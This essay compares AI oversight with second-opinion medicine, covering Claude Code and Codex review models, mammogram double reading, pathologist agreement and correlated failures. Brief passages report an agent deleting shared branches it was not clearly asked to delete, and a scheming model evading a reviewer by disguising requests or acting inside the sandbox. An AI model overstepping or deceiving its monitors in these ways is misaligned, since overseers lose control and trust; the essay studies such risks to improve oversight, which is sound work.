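# Escalating to fallible overseers, with evidence from second-opinion medicine

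## What does it mean to escalate to an overseer who may be wrong?

Escalation means passing a decision to someone better placed to make it. Developers of AI systems rely on it when they have a model handle routine cases and hand the hard or risky ones to a stronger model or a person. This helps only if the recipient gives a better answer than the sender would have, which isn't guaranteed, especially on hard cases. Breast screening programs have used a comparable arrangement for decades. Two people read the same mammogram (an X-ray of the breast), someone settles their disagreements, and later diagnoses show who was wrong.

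### A command and a mammogram

Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes a user who asked a coding agent, a language model that runs commands on a computer, to "clean up old branches", meaning disused lines of development in a code repository. The agent listed the branches on the shared server, picked some by a pattern and issued a command to delete them. The user may have meant only the copies on their own machine.

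If the agent had been unsure and had stopped, it could have asked a stronger model and, if that did not settle the matter, the user. Both steps exist in products. Anthropic's *The advisor strategy* describes a smaller Claude model that does the work and consults a larger one when it meets a decision it cannot solve. The larger model returns a plan, a correction or a signal to stop. OpenAI's coding agent, Codex, works inside a sandbox, a boundary within which it may act freely. OpenAI's *Auto-review* describes a separate reviewer model that approves or denies actions that cross this boundary and gives a reason. After a denial, the agent must find a safer route or stop and ask the user. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) gives an illustrative snapshot from inside OpenAI. Out of 10,000 actions, 720 went to the reviewer,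 which denied 7. The agent found another way in 4 of those cases and stopped to ask the user in the other 3.

Routine breast screening in England provides a medical example. One reader sees a faint abnormality on a woman's images and would *recall* her for further tests, the screening equivalent of raising an alarm. Another reader sees nothing of concern, so a third looks at the images and decides. *Service and clinical impacts of reader bias in breast cancer screening* notes that this kind of *double reading*, with a third reader for disagreements, is the European standard, while a single reader is the norm in the United States.

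Both are *escalation chains*, in which a *first decider* judges the case and an *overseer*, who may also be wrong, reviews it and may pass it on. Screening fits this description a little loosely, because the second reader sees every mammogram whatever the first one thought. Escalation in the strict sense begins when the two readers disagree and the case goes to *arbitration*. Public Health England's *Guidance on who can undertake arbitration* (2016) allows for a single third reader or a panel, and some services also discuss the cases that both readers flagged.

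The *trigger* is the rule that decides which cases to escalate. In screening, it is usually disagreement. In Codex, it is a fixed boundary. With Anthropic's advisor, the agent chooses when to ask. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (2026) uses a model's running estimate of whether its answer will be wrong.

Chains also differ in what the overseer sees. In a *blinded reading*, the second reader cannot see the first reader's decision. UK reporting systems let the second reader look it up. *Optimising breast cancer screening reading* reports that European guidance used to recommend blinding but later dropped the recommendation except for research. Anthropic's *Escalate hard decisions with the advisor tool* specifies that the advisor, an AI overseer, receives the whole conversation, so it is not blinded. The classifier in Anthropic's auto mode, a model that allows or blocks commands, gets the user's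 messages and the agent's commands but not the agent's explanations, so that the agent cannot persuade it to approve them. This blinding is still partial, because anyone who reviews a proposed command can see what the first decider wanted to do.

Overseers also differ in whether their decisions are final. An arbitrator's decision is final. The advisor only offers guidance, which Claude generally follows, but Claude raises the conflict when its own evidence contradicts a specific point. In Codex, a user can override a denial, but only for one retry of that exact action, and the reviewer model examines the retry and may refuse again.

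### Counting the errors

According to the NHS Breast Screening Programme, 8 of every 1,000 women who attend screening receive a diagnosis of cancer, and around 3 of the others develop an *interval cancer*, one that doctors diagnose after a clear screen and before the next appointment three years later. The European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* (2019) estimates that, with double reading, readers unnecessarily recall 40 healthy women per 1,000 screened.

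| | Cancer | No cancer | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Recalled | 8 | 40 | 48 |
| Passed as clear | 3 | 949 | 952 |
| Total | 11 | 989 | 1,000 |

The 3 are *misses*, harmful cases passed as safe, and the 40 are *false alarms*, safe cases flagged as harmful. *Sensitivity* is the share of harmful cases flagged, here 8 out of 11, or 73%. *Specificity* is the share of safe cases passed, here 949 out of 989, or 96%. The same table works for an agent's commands, with dangerous commands in place of cancers. Anthropic's engineers instead report the false-negative rate, which is the share of harmful cases missed (here 27%), and the false-positive rate, which is the share of safe cases flagged (here 4%).

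Overall accuracy is close to useless in a table like this, because the readers are right about 957 women, while a reader who never recalled anybody would be right about 989.

The 73% also depends on the *reference standard*, which is the evidence that scorers treat as settling the truth, such as a biopsy, years of follow-up or the opinion of an expert panel. In the table, every interval cancer counts as a miss, but the NHS programme estimates that about 80% of interval cancers showed no sign at the previous screen. If only the remaining fifth count, there are 0.6 misses per 1,000 women and sensitivity is 8 out of 8.6, or 93%. Even that fifth depends on the judgement of people looking back at old images, who are fallible too. For every 100 interval cancers reviewed, the programme classes 13 as cancers most screeners would not have detected and 7 as cancers most would have.

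Sensitivity and specificity describe a single judge or a whole chain, but measuring what the overseer contributes requires two more rates. Suppose an agent escalates 100 commands, and its own provisional verdict would have been right on 80 of them and wrong on 20. The overseer corrects 15 of the 20 wrong verdicts, a *correction rate* of 75%, and turns 8 of the 80 right verdicts wrong, a *harmful-override rate* of 10%. Errors fall from 20 to 13. With the same correction rate but a harmful-override rate of 20%, the overseer would turn 16 right verdicts wrong, and the chain would make 21 errors, one more than the agent alone.

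Neither rate covers the cases that nobody escalates. When both readers pass a mammogram that shows a cancer, they agree, so no arbitrator sees it. The *joint miss rate* is the share of harmful cases that every judge in the chain misses. If two readers each miss 20% of cancers and their mistakes are unrelated, 4% of cancers will get past both. The share is higher if the readers have *correlated errors*, meaning they err on the same cases more often than chance would produce.

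When only disagreements go to arbitration, the arbitrator can clear a woman whom one reader flagged but cannot recall anyone whom both readers cleared. This is why Public Health England could state that an arbitrator "cannot increase the sensitivity of the screen reading", only its specificity, compared with recalling every woman whom either reader flagged. The full chain can still find more cancers than a single reader, because the second reader flags some women whom the first did not.

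### The overseer as oracle

Many designs for AI escalation don't account for the overseer's errors. In *Fail Fast, or Ask*, Zellinger and Thomson (2025) built a system in which a language model answers mathematics questions and defers to a human expert when it is unsure. They acknowledge that their method treats the expert as an "omniscient oracle" who answers every question instantly and perfectly. They say the same of two other designs from 2025, a deferral system for healthcare by Strong, Men and Noble and a cascade of language models by Fanconi and van der Schaar.

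The assumption enters through the scoring. Zellinger and Thomson report accuracy on the questions the model keeps, and the deferred questions drop out of the sum. To put them back, write *r* for the share of questions the model defers, *E* for its error rate on those it keeps and *h* for the expert's error rate on those it defers. The error rate of the whole chain is then

(1 − *r*) × *E* + *r* × *h*.

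An oracle has *h* = 0. Suppose a model working alone errs on 3% of questions, but on only 1% of those it keeps after deferring the hardest tenth. If an oracle answers the deferred questions, the chain errs on 0.9% of all questions. If an expert answers them and gets a fifth wrong, the chain errs on 2.9%, so the expert's work barely improves on the model alone.

Zellinger and Thomson warn that *h*, which has to be low, is the expert's error rate on the difficult questions, where the model tends to fail. This may be higher than the expert's ordinary error rate, so a fifth is not as high as it may sound. If people and models find the same questions hard, deferring selects the cases on which the expert is weakest, an effect they call "accuracy drag". They even suggest that an exam for choosing the experts should contain only questions that demand ingenuity, since a very able mathematician may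 do badly on routine ones out of boredom.

*Act or Escalate?* (DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju, 2026) models when an agent should ask a human. It gives escalation a fixed labour cost *c*ₗ and a wrong action a larger cost *c*𝑤. An agent that estimates its chance of being right as *p* should escalate whenever *p* is below 1 − *c*ₗ/*c*𝑤. If a mistake costs four times as much as a person's attention, the threshold is 75%. The human is an oracle in this model, because the right answer is by definition whatever the human prefers, so escalating never produces an error. This assumption is reasonable when the task is to predict which of two films a viewer will rate higher. It is less reasonable for loan applications, another of the paper's tasks, because the lender's recorded decision may have been a poor one. It fails for a command that deletes a colleague's work, because the user can approve the command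 and be wrong about what it does.

If the human errs on a share *q* of escalated cases, and those errors are as harmful as the agent's, the agent should escalate only when its probability of being right, *p*, is below 1 − *c*ₗ/*c*𝑤 − *q*. Here *c*ₗ is the loss from asking and *c*𝑤 is the loss from an error. A *q* of 10% lowers the threshold from 75% to 65%, so an agent tuned for an overseer who is always right escalates too often.

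Some researchers do model an expert who makes mistakes. In learning to defer, they train a model together with its rule for handing cases to an expert. Mou and Wynn (2026) point out in *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift* that most of this work still treats the expert's reliability as fixed and overlooks fatigue and cognitive bias. Assuming fixed reliability is milder than assuming perfection, but it could mislead anyone who measures an overseer's reliability when the overseer is rested and then relies on that figure all day.

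The companies that sell these chains are more candid about the model in the middle. OpenAI acknowledges that its reviewer can make mistakes, especially in adversarial or unusual contexts. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) advises users to review the agent's actions themselves for high-stakes changes to production systems. That puts a person at the end of the chain, so the error rate that matters is that person's error rate on those changes.

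### From screening to AI agents

Screening is a useful comparison because it shares three difficulties with AI oversight. One is that the judges resemble each other. The NHS Breast Screening Programme's *Guidance for radiology and advanced radiographic practice* requires readers to train at nationally approved centres and take part in external quality-assurance schemes. This helps maintain standards, but it may also lead readers to overlook the same things. Similarly, the Codex reviewer is itself a Codex agent, and Anthropic's tool accepts only Claude models as advisors.

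Harmful cases are also rare in both settings. In the table above, five of every six recalled women are healthy, and in OpenAI's snapshot the reviewer approved 713 requests for every 7 it denied. An overseer who sees almost only safe cases gets little practice with harmful ones.

It can also take years to learn that an overseer was wrong. An interval cancer can take up to three years to appear, and the NHS programme uses cancer detection as a proxy for deaths prevented because it has no real-time data on mortality. Errors may be even harder to discover when the overseer is supervising agents. A recalled woman has further tests, which soon show whether the alarm was false, but a blocked command never runs, so usually nobody finds out what it would have done. Anthropic's engineers collected real examples of agents overstepping from sessions where an employee had denied the action or someone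 flagged it afterwards. Such a collection cannot include an action that a person wrongly approved and whose harm nobody noticed.

The differences are at least as large. A second radiologist is a different person from the first, even if they trained similarly, whereas a model can oversee a copy of itself. Anthropic lists one Opus model advising another as a pairing for high-stakes tasks "where an independent check matters more than cost". How independent such a check can be is an empirical question with no real counterpart in screening. A model's weakness is also present wherever the model runs, while a radiologist's weakness affects only the films that radiologist reads.

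Developers who answer permission prompts may also make more decisions than specialists who read mammograms. The current edition of the European Commission's *European guidelines on breast cancer screening and diagnosis* suggests that a reader should read between 3,500 and 11,000 mammograms a year, though on evidence of very low certainty. Anthropic estimates that developers face dozens or hundreds of security decisions a day from permission prompts, often in the middle of other work. At a hundred a day, a developer would reach 11,000 decisions in 110 days, without the specialist's training or audits.

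Unlike a mammogram, which stays the same whatever the readers decide, an agent that is denied can try again by another route, and each attempt gives the overseer another chance to make a mistake. Codex and Claude Code therefore both cap the attempts. Codex interrupts the agent's turn after 3 denials in a row, or 10 within the last 50 reviews. Claude Code goes back to the human after 3 denials in a row, or 20 in a session.

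Medicine also expects the arbitrator to be at least as skilled as the readers. Public Health England asked that arbitrators have more than two years' experience in breast screening and read more than 5,000 films a year. Anthropic similarly requires an advisor model to rank at or above the model it advises. No such rule applies to the person at the end of the chain, who may know less than the agent about the code, the command and its consequences. Breast screening provides little evidence about overseers who are less skilled than the first decider.

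Evidence from second-opinion medicine does not cover a first decider that wants the wrong outcome. Anthropic lists four reasons why an agent might take a dangerous action: excessive zeal, honest mistakes, hostile instructions planted in material it reads, and a goal of its own, though the company says it does not currently see the last in practice. Trębacz and colleagues warn that their reviewer offers no protection against a model that strategically hides its intent, because such a model could word its request to look harmless or do its damage inside the sandbox, where no review takes place. Radiologists make mistakes, but they do not choose which films the second reader sees or retouch them first. Error rates from screening therefore come from honest mistakes, and an overseer facing a model that is trying to deceive it should expect to do worse.

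## How often do expert readers disagree, and what does a second one add?

Expert readers agree about most mammograms because most mammograms show nothing suspicious. They agree far less about women whom at least one reader would recall. *Interobserver variability of recall decisions between mammography readers in the English NHS* (Quinn, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2026) documents both patterns in the decisions on 401,682 women at 22 English screening centres between December 2012 and November 2014. Two readers from a pool of 192 looked at each woman's images and separately decided whether to recall her.

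The data came from the CO-OPS trial, which required every reader to examine at least 5,000 mammograms a year. Quinn and colleagues left out any woman whose second reader reported seeing the first opinion, though they concede that some readers may have seen it without reporting it.

The two readers agreed on 93.6% of women at first screens and 97.2% at later screens. Quinn and colleagues attribute the difference to earlier images, which are available for comparison only when a woman has attended before.

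| | Second reader recalls | Second reader passes | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| First reader recalls | 5,179 | 3,076 | 8,255 |
| First reader passes | 2,466 | 75,566 | 78,032 |
| Total | 7,645 | 78,642 | 86,287 |

At least one reader flagged 10,721 of these women, and both flagged 5,179, or 48%. At later screens the figure was 46% (7,488 of 16,208). So when at least one experienced reader flagged a woman for recall, both did about half the time, and the earlier images did not improve that rate. Overall agreement rose at later screens because readers flagged a far smaller share of women.

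Readers who recall more women also disagree more. Quinn and colleagues sorted readers by their recall rates over six months, then measured their agreement over the next six. Pairs agreed most when both readers had low recall rates and least when both had high ones. Readers with high recall rates each seem to recall a different set of extra women, since they would agree with each other if they were all reacting to the same faint signs. Fewer than a third of the women recalled in this program have cancer, so most of those extra recalls are false alarms. An overseer has a good chance of removing a false alarm that only one reader raises.

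Agreement varies between programs too. Quinn and colleagues cite an Irish study in which seven readers agreed on 99% of mammograms and a Korean study in which agreement was 88.7% on a test set of 1,000 images.

### What happens to kappa when recall is rare

Percentage agreement, like overall accuracy, makes readers look better than they are when alarms are rare. A second reader who passed every woman without opening the images would still have agreed with the first on 78,032 of 86,287 women, or 90.4%. Likewise, the reviewer model in OpenAI's snapshot denied 7 of 720 requests, so a reviewer that approved everything would have agreed with it 99% of the time.

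Researchers usually correct for this with Cohen's kappa, which compares the agreement they observe with the agreement they would expect from luck:

κ = (*p*ₒ − *p*ₑ) / (1 − *p*ₑ)

Here *p*ₒ is the observed share of agreement, and *p*ₑ is the share that would result if each reader kept their own recall rate but chose which women to recall at random. A kappa of 0 means agreement no better than chance, and 1 means perfect agreement.

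At first screens, the first reader recalled 9.57% of women and the second recalled 8.86%. By chance alone, both would recall the same woman 0.0957 × 0.0886 = 0.8% of the time and both would pass her 0.9043 × 0.9114 = 82.4% of the time. The agreement expected by chance, *p*ₑ, is therefore 83.3%. Kappa is (0.9358 − 0.8327) / (1 − 0.8327) = 0.616, which counts as "substantial" agreement on a widely used scale.

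But *p*ₑ depends on how common recall is. If two readers disagreed about the same number of women but each recalled half of everyone they saw, agreement by luck would be only 50%, and kappa would be 0.87. At later screens, disagreements fell from 64 to 28 per 1,000 women, but agreement by luck rose to 92.8%, so kappa barely changed, at 0.618. Kappa can even reverse a comparison. It was higher for women with cancer than for women without, although readers agreed less often about the women with cancer.

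Quinn and colleagues conclude that kappa is unsuitable for screening. They recommend percentage agreement, the prevalence-adjusted bias-adjusted kappa (PABAK) or Gwet's agreement coefficient instead. With two possible decisions, PABAK is 2*p*ₒ − 1, which comes to 0.87 at first screens. Gwet's coefficient uses a much lower estimate of chance agreement (16.7% here) and comes to 0.92.

Kappas should not be compared between groups with different recall rates, but the proposed replacements, PABAK and Gwet's coefficient, have their own weakness. For the imaginary second reader who passes every woman without looking, PABAK would be 0.81 and Gwet's coefficient 0.89, which both look excellent, while kappa would be exactly 0. Publishing the four counts in the table is safer, because anyone can then work out how often the readers agreed about the alarms. A developer's report that two AI reviewers "agree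 97% of the time" gives almost no information without the counts.

### Pathologists against an expert panel

Two readers can agree and both be wrong, so checking their accuracy requires a reference standard. In breast screening, that standard is usually a biopsy, a tissue sample that a pathologist examines under a microscope. The B-Path study tested how well one pathologist's reading serves as that standard.

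In *Diagnostic concordance among pathologists interpreting breast biopsy specimens*, Elmore, Longton and Carney (2015) divided 240 biopsies into four sets of 60 and had 115 practising pathologists from eight US states read one set each. The pathologists saw one slide per case, had no access to anyone else's opinion, and produced 6,900 readings in total. Three specialists in breast pathology had already read all 240 cases independently and then settled on a reference diagnosis for each by discussion.

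The diagnoses fell into four categories of increasing severity. Benign tissue without atypia is harmless. Atypia means abnormal cells that raise the risk of a later cancer. In *ductal carcinoma in situ* (DCIS), the cancerous cells are confined to the milk ducts, and in invasive cancer they have spread beyond the ducts. *Evaluation of 12 strategies for obtaining second opinions to improve interpretation* (Elmore, Tosteson and colleagues, 2016) gives the error rates of a single pathologist.

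| Panel's diagnosis | Biopsies | Readings that differed from the panel |
|---|---|---|
| Benign without atypia | 72 | 12.9% |
| Atypia | 72 | 52.2% |
| Ductal carcinoma in situ | 73 | 15.9% |
| Invasive cancer | 23 | 3.9% |
| All | 240 | 24.7% |

Pathologists rarely mistook an invasive cancer for something milder. On atypia, they disagreed with the panel more often than they agreed, with 35% of readings too mild and 17% too severe. A reading that is too mild may leave a woman without the extra surveillance she needs, and one that is too severe may lead to surgery or radiation she doesn't need.

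The researchers deliberately included many hard cases and caution that this may have inflated the error rate, so the 24.7% should not be applied to everyday pathology. Atypia made up 30% of the test set but 63% of the errors. In a hypothetical caseload of 70% benign tissue, 20% invasive cancer and 5% each of atypia and DCIS, the same pathologists would differ from the panel on about 13% of cases. They also saw only one slide per case, whereas in practice they could have ordered more slides or special stains, or asked a colleague.

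The panel was fallible too. Its three members agreed unanimously on only 180 of the 240 cases before discussing them, and their separate readings on atypia matched the eventual consensus 80% of the time. There is also no evidence that the panel's diagnoses predict patient outcomes better than those of the pathologists it judged. An "error" on atypia is therefore a disagreement with three respected colleagues, and some of these disagreements may arise because the category has no clear boundary. AI oversight has similar cases. Even a panel with plenty of time can be unsure whether a user authorized a deletion, and an error rate measured on such cases partly reflects how vague the question is.

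Two pathologists who read the same biopsy agreed 70.4% of the time, with a kappa of 0.58. Mammogram readers had a similar kappa, 0.616, but agreed 93.6% of the time, which is another reason not to compare kappas across settings.

### Three ways to combine two readings

There are three basic rules for turning two readers' opinions into one decision. A program can recall a woman if *either* reader flags her, recall her only if *both* do, or follow the readers when they agree and *arbitrate* when they don't.

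The either rule, which recalls a woman if either reader flags her, catches the most cancers and raises the most false alarms. If two readers have sensitivities *s*₁ and *s*₂ and miss cancers independently, together they catch 1 − (1 − *s*₁)(1 − *s*₂) of them. For two readers who each miss 20%, that is 96%. If each also correctly clears 95% of healthy women, together they clear only 90%. Under the both rule, which recalls a woman only if both readers flag her, they would catch 64% of cancers and clear 99.8% of healthy women. The either rule adds less sensitivity when the readers' errors are correlated.

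Arbitration falls between the either rule and the both rule. An arbitrator who recalled every woman the readers disagreed about would reproduce the either rule, and one who cleared them all would reproduce the both rule. Any benefit from arbitration therefore depends on how well the arbitrator can tell cancers from false alarms among the disputed cases. Quinn and colleagues' counts can be used to calculate how many women each rule would have recalled.

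| Rule | First screens | Later screens |
|---|---|---|
| First reader alone | 8,255 (9.6%) | 12,308 (3.9%) |
| Recall if either reader flags | 10,721 (12.4%) | 16,208 (5.1%) |
| Recall only if both flag | 5,179 (6.0%) | 7,488 (2.4%) |
| Arbitration (what happened) | 6,491 (7.5%) | 9,488 (3.0%) |

The number of women recalled differs twofold depending on the rule, even with the same readers and images. Arbitration recalled a number much closer to that of the "both" rule, since arbitrators cleared most of the disputed women. The readers disagreed about 14,262 women, so arbitration required a further look at roughly 36 of every 1,000 mammograms.

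An AI developer who has two reviewers check each command faces the same choice. If either reviewer can stop a command, false alarms from both will block safe commands. If both must object to stop a command, one inattentive reviewer can let a dangerous one through.

### England and the Netherlands

Two large studies of digital mammography show what a second reader adds under different rules. *Double Reading in Breast Cancer Screening* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2018) covers a year of routine data on 805,206 women from 33 centres in England, where disagreements go to arbitration. Quinn and colleagues took their blinded subset from the same CO-OPS data, so the two papers are not independent evidence.

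The first reader flagged 38,295 women (4.76%) for recall. Adding everyone the second reader flagged raised the total to 49,857 (6.19%). Arbitration then cut it to 32,863 (4.08%), fewer than the first reader alone would have recalled. Of the 7,055 cancers the program found, 627 (8.9%) were in women only the second reader had flagged.

The full chain found more cancers and recalled fewer women than the first reader alone would have. Subtracting the cancers from the recalls suggests that it also raised about 6,000 fewer false alarms. This reduction came from arbitration. On their own, the second readers added 11,562 women to the recall list, of whom 627 had a cancer that the program found. Without an arbitrator, each extra cancer would have come with up to 17 false alarms.

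The 627 is also a gross figure. Arbitrators sometimes clear a woman whom the first reader correctly flagged. Her cancer is then not counted in the 7,055, though a first reader working alone would have found it. The net gain from second reading with arbitration is 627 minus the number of these cases.

Coolen, Voogd and colleagues (2018), in *Impact of the second reader on screening outcome at blinded double reading*, followed 99,013 consecutive screens that 13 radiologists read in blinded pairs in the southern Netherlands between July 2013 and January 2015. Either reader could recall a woman, and nobody arbitrated when they disagreed.

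| | First reader alone | Either reader | Added by the second |
|---|---|---|---|
| Women recalled | 2,928 | 3,540 | 612 |
| Cancers found | 616 | 698 | 82 |
| Cancers found per 1,000 screens | 6.2 | 7.0 | 0.8 |
| False alarms | 2,312 | 2,842 | 530 |
| False alarms per 1,000 screens | 23.4 | 28.7 | 5.4 |

The second reader found 82 more cancers but also raised 530 more false alarms, or about 6.5 for each cancer. The first reader's recalls included 3.8 false alarms for each cancer. Coolen and colleagues describe the share of recalled women who had cancer as comparable under single and double reading, at 21.0% and 19.7%. But the double-reading figure combines the second reader's recalls with the first reader's much larger number. Among the 612 women whom only the second reader flagged, 13.4% had cancer. That figure is more relevant to deciding whether to pay for a second reader, because it covers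 only the recalls that the second reader adds.

The second reader detected an extra 0.78 cancers per 1,000 screens in England and 0.83 in the Netherlands. Recalls fell by 14% in England but rose by 21% in the Netherlands because the two programs have different rules for handling disagreements between readers. The similarity in cancers detected may be partly luck, since the programs also differ in other ways. Dutch women attend every two years instead of every three, and Dutch readers recall fewer women to start with.

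In both studies, "single reading" means the first opinion of a reader who knew that a colleague would check the same images, a weakness that is hard to avoid. Coolen and colleagues admit they cannot be sure radiologists would read the same way if nobody were checking after them. A lone reader might take more care and miss less, in which case these studies overstate the benefit of a second reader. A lone reader might also recall more women out of caution. The same problem could arise with an AI agent if its behavior depends on whether it expects a review.

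### Who the second reader is, and what they cost

Readers can differ widely in how many cancers they find, which an average gain does not show. *Inter-observer variability in mammography screening and effect of type and number* (Duijm, Louwman and colleagues, 2009) studied eight Dutch radiologists reading 106,093 screening mammograms on film. Reading alone, the radiologists would have caught 63.9% of cancers on average, with individual rates from 51.5% to 75.0%. All eight read more than 6,500 mammograms a year, and how many months they had worked in screening was unrelated to how many cancers they found.

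Adding a second radiologist and discussing disagreements raised average sensitivity from 63.9% to 68.6%. That gain was under 5 percentage points, while the best and worst readers differed by more than 23. Replacing a weak reader may therefore do more good than adding an average one, though the individual figures are uncertain because each is based on a modest number of cancers. Two of the eight radiologists, both breast specialists, found 25 of the 37 extra cancers detected by second readers.

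The rule for settling disagreements made little difference in this study because the two readers rarely disagreed. The second reader could see the first opinion, although the radiologists tried not to look before deciding. Recalling every woman flagged by either reader would have raised sensitivity to 68.8%, with two more cancers found and 25 more recalls. Each extra cancer found by the second reader came with 2.7 additional false alarms, compared with 6.5 in the later Dutch series. These readers recalled just over 1% of women and missed around a third of cancers, so the cancers left for a colleague to find may have been easier to tell from healthy tissue.

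Duijm and colleagues also tested readers with less training. Two radiographers, the staff who take the images, read every mammogram before the radiologists did. If women had been recalled whenever one radiologist or either radiographer flagged them, the three readers would have caught 75.2% of cancers, more than two radiologists did. Each extra cancer caught would have come with nearly eight false alarms, and some of the advantage comes from recalling women on a single reader's flag. Still, this is rare evidence that an additional judge can be useful without being more qualified than the first, if the extra false alarms are acceptable.

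An overseer has less to correct when the first decider is already good. In its review of the evidence, the European Commission's guideline panel noted that double reading of mammograms brings more benefit where readers have less experience, and that it tends to increase recalls and false alarms among readers who see 5,000 or more mammograms a year.

In *Cost-Effectiveness of Double Reading versus Single Reading of Mammograms*, Posso, Carles and colleagues (2016) report the least favourable result for double reading, from a study of 28,636 women in Barcelona. Double reading, with consensus or arbitration for disagreements, found 148 cancers, while the first reader alone would have found 137. Finding the 11 extra cancers cost €183,523, or €16,684 each, about twice the €8,287 per cancer under single reading. They conclude that double reading does not appear cost-effective with digital images.

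Their doubt rests partly on the difference in detection rates, 5.17 against 4.78 per 1,000, which is far from statistically significant. But both figures describe the same women, and the second reading did find 11 more cancers among them. The uncertainty is about how many it would find in the next 28,636 women. The 8% increase is also close to what other programs report. Whether €16,684 is too much to pay for finding one more cancer depends on how much finding it is worth, which varies from one cancer to another.

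### Would the extra cancers have done any harm?

Screening finds some cancers that grow so slowly that they would never have caused the woman problems in her lifetime. Finding one of these is *overdiagnosis*, and it leads to surgery or other treatment that cannot help her. If second readers mostly find cancers of this kind, some of the increase in detection harms women.

The English data partly support the objection. Among the cancers that only the second reader flagged, 30.5% were DCIS, which may never become invasive, compared with 22.0% of the rest. The invasive ones were smaller, averaging 14.2 mm across instead of 16.7 mm. They were also more likely to be low grade, meaning the cells looked less aggressive, and fewer had spread to the lymph nodes. In the Dutch series, 59% of the second reader's invasive cancers were of the lowest grade, compared with 40% of the first reader's, but the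 other differences were small enough to be due to chance. In Barcelona, the second reading added only six in situ cancers, a 25% increase, and five invasive ones, a 4.5% increase.

In *Does double reading improve breast cancer screening?*, a news report on the English findings, Yee says the clinical significance of the extra cancers is debated. The numbers somewhat limit the concern about DCIS in particular. Of the 600 second-reader cancers whose type Taylor-Phillips and colleagues could compare, 417 were invasive and 183 were in situ, about 51 more in situ cases than if the share had been the same as among the other cancers. Some small invasive cancers may also be harmless, so these figures don't cap the total amount of overdiagnosis.

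Defenders of double reading can also point out that early detection would produce the same pattern. The second reader can add only what the first reader missed, and readers miss small, faint tumours more often than large ones. A dangerous cancer that a reader catches two years early is small and has not spread, just like a harmless one. Size and grade at diagnosis therefore can't fully distinguish early detection of dangerous cancers from detection of harmless ones.

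Interval cancers, which surface between one screening appointment and the next, are more informative. Finding extra cancers at screening should reduce interval cancers if the extra ones were dangerous and growing, but not if they were all harmless. The European Commission pooled seven studies and estimated that double reading raises detection by 8%. From a separate pool of three studies covering 235,708 mammograms, it estimated that double reading reduces interval cancers by 22% (95% confidence interval 5% to 36%). On its face, this reduction is good evidence that the extra cancers were not all harmless.

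The evidence on interval cancers is weaker than it looks. In one of the three studies, Duijm and colleagues had no group of women screened by only one radiologist, so they used the first opinions to work out what single reading "would have" achieved. Estimating interval cancers this way requires assuming that the cancers only the second reader caught would otherwise have appeared as interval cancers, which is the point in dispute. Posso and colleagues make this assumption in the Barcelona study, which is not among the three. They report 16 interval cancers under double reading and 27 under single reading, and the difference is exactly the 11 cancers that the second reading added. They also cite separate evidence that detecting DCIS reduces interval cancers, which is a better argument because it doesn't depend on that assumption.

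The Commission's figures on cancer stage are also inconclusive. Per 100,000 mammograms, double reading found an estimated 4 more in situ cancers, 5 more at stage I, 2 more at stage II and 1 more at stage III. The estimated increase is not limited to the earliest stages, but each estimate is compatible with no difference.

The same doubt could apply to a second reviewer of an AI agent's commands. If most of the additional commands the reviewer blocks would have caused only trivial damage, the number of blocks overstates the benefit. Unlike radiologists, developers can run some of the blocked commands in an isolated copy of the system to see what they would have done.

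The Commission conditionally recommends double reading, partly because only one of the studies it reviewed used digital images. When its panel voted on the size of the benefit, 10 members called it small, 9 called it moderate and 1 abstained. The panel found no estimates of how double reading affects deaths from breast cancer.

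## Why do two readers miss the same cases?

Two readers who work separately tend to miss the same faint tumours, because these are hard for both of them to see. If each reader misses 20% of cancers, the share missed by both will probably be higher than the 4% expected if their mistakes were unrelated.

Suppose four cancers in five are easy to spot and any reader misses 5% of them, while the rest are hard and any reader misses 80%. Each reader then misses 20% of cancers overall. Both miss an easy cancer 0.25% of the time and a hard one 64% of the time, so together they miss 0.8 × 0.25% + 0.2 × 64% = 13% of all cancers. The second reader catches 80% of all cancers but only 35% of the ones the first reader missed, because most of those are hard.

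### The covariance formula

The same reasoning works for any mixture of cases. Write *m*₁(*x*) for the chance that the first reader misses a particular cancer *x*, and *m*₂(*x*) for the second reader's chance. If they read separately, the chance that both miss it is *m*₁(*x*) × *m*₂(*x*). Averaging this product over all cancers gives the joint miss rate, and by the definition of covariance that average is

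joint miss rate = *m*₁ × *m*₂ + cov(*m*₁(*x*), *m*₂(*x*)),

where *m*₁ and *m*₂ are the readers' average miss rates. To find the covariance, take how far each reader's chance of missing a given cancer lies above or below that reader's average, multiply the two differences, and average the result over all cancers. It is positive when the cancers that give one reader trouble also give the other trouble. In the example, easy cancers lie 15 points below the average for both readers and hard ones 60 points above it. The covariance is 0.8 × 0.15² + 0.2 × 0.60² = 9%, which added to the 4% gives 13%.

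The formula comes from software engineering. Designers of flight controls and reactor safety systems hoped to run several programs, written by separate teams from the same specification, so that the correct programs would outvote a faulty one. In *A Theoretical Basis for the Analysis of Redundant Software*, Eckhardt and Lee (1985) treated each program as a random draw from all the programs that programmers might write, and defined the difficulty of an input as the share of those programs that would fail on it. Two such programs have the same chance as each other of failing on any given input, so the covariance becomes the variance of the difficulty, which is never negative. They proved that separately written programs fail independently only if every input is equally hard.

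They illustrate this with two coins whose only connection is that they face the same condition. Each coin has a 40% chance of landing tails under one condition and a 60% chance under another. If the two conditions are equally likely, each coin lands tails half the time, but both land tails 26% of the time instead of 25%.

Variation in difficulty makes two readers miss the same cancers more often than independence predicts, whatever the average difficulty. If every reader had an even chance of missing every cancer, the task would be very hard, but two readers would both miss a quarter of cancers, exactly as independence predicts.

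Assuming independence is most misleading when failures are rare, because multiplying two small numbers gives a tiny one. *Modelling software design diversity* (Littlewood, Popov and Strigini, 2001) gives an invented example in which 99% of inputs cause no trouble for any program, and a typical program fails on 0.58% of inputs overall. If failures were independent, two programs would both fail on about 0.003% of inputs. In the example, they both fail on 0.37%, about 110 times as many. Adding the second program still removes about a third of the failures, but multiplying the two failure rates would predict that it removes nearly all of them. A developer whose two reviewers each miss 1% of dangerous commands would make the same mistake by calculating a joint miss rate of 1 in 10,000.

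Adding more judges does not solve the problem quickly. Eckhardt and Lee calculated how many programs would have to vote to keep the majority's failure rate below one in a billion inputs, using an invented spread of difficulty that they considered plausible. If the programs failed independently, 5 would be enough, but their model requires 17. On an input where most programs fail, adding voters makes the majority more likely to be wrong. If each program has a 60% chance of being wrong, the majority is wrong 65% of the time with three programs and 68% with five.

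### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

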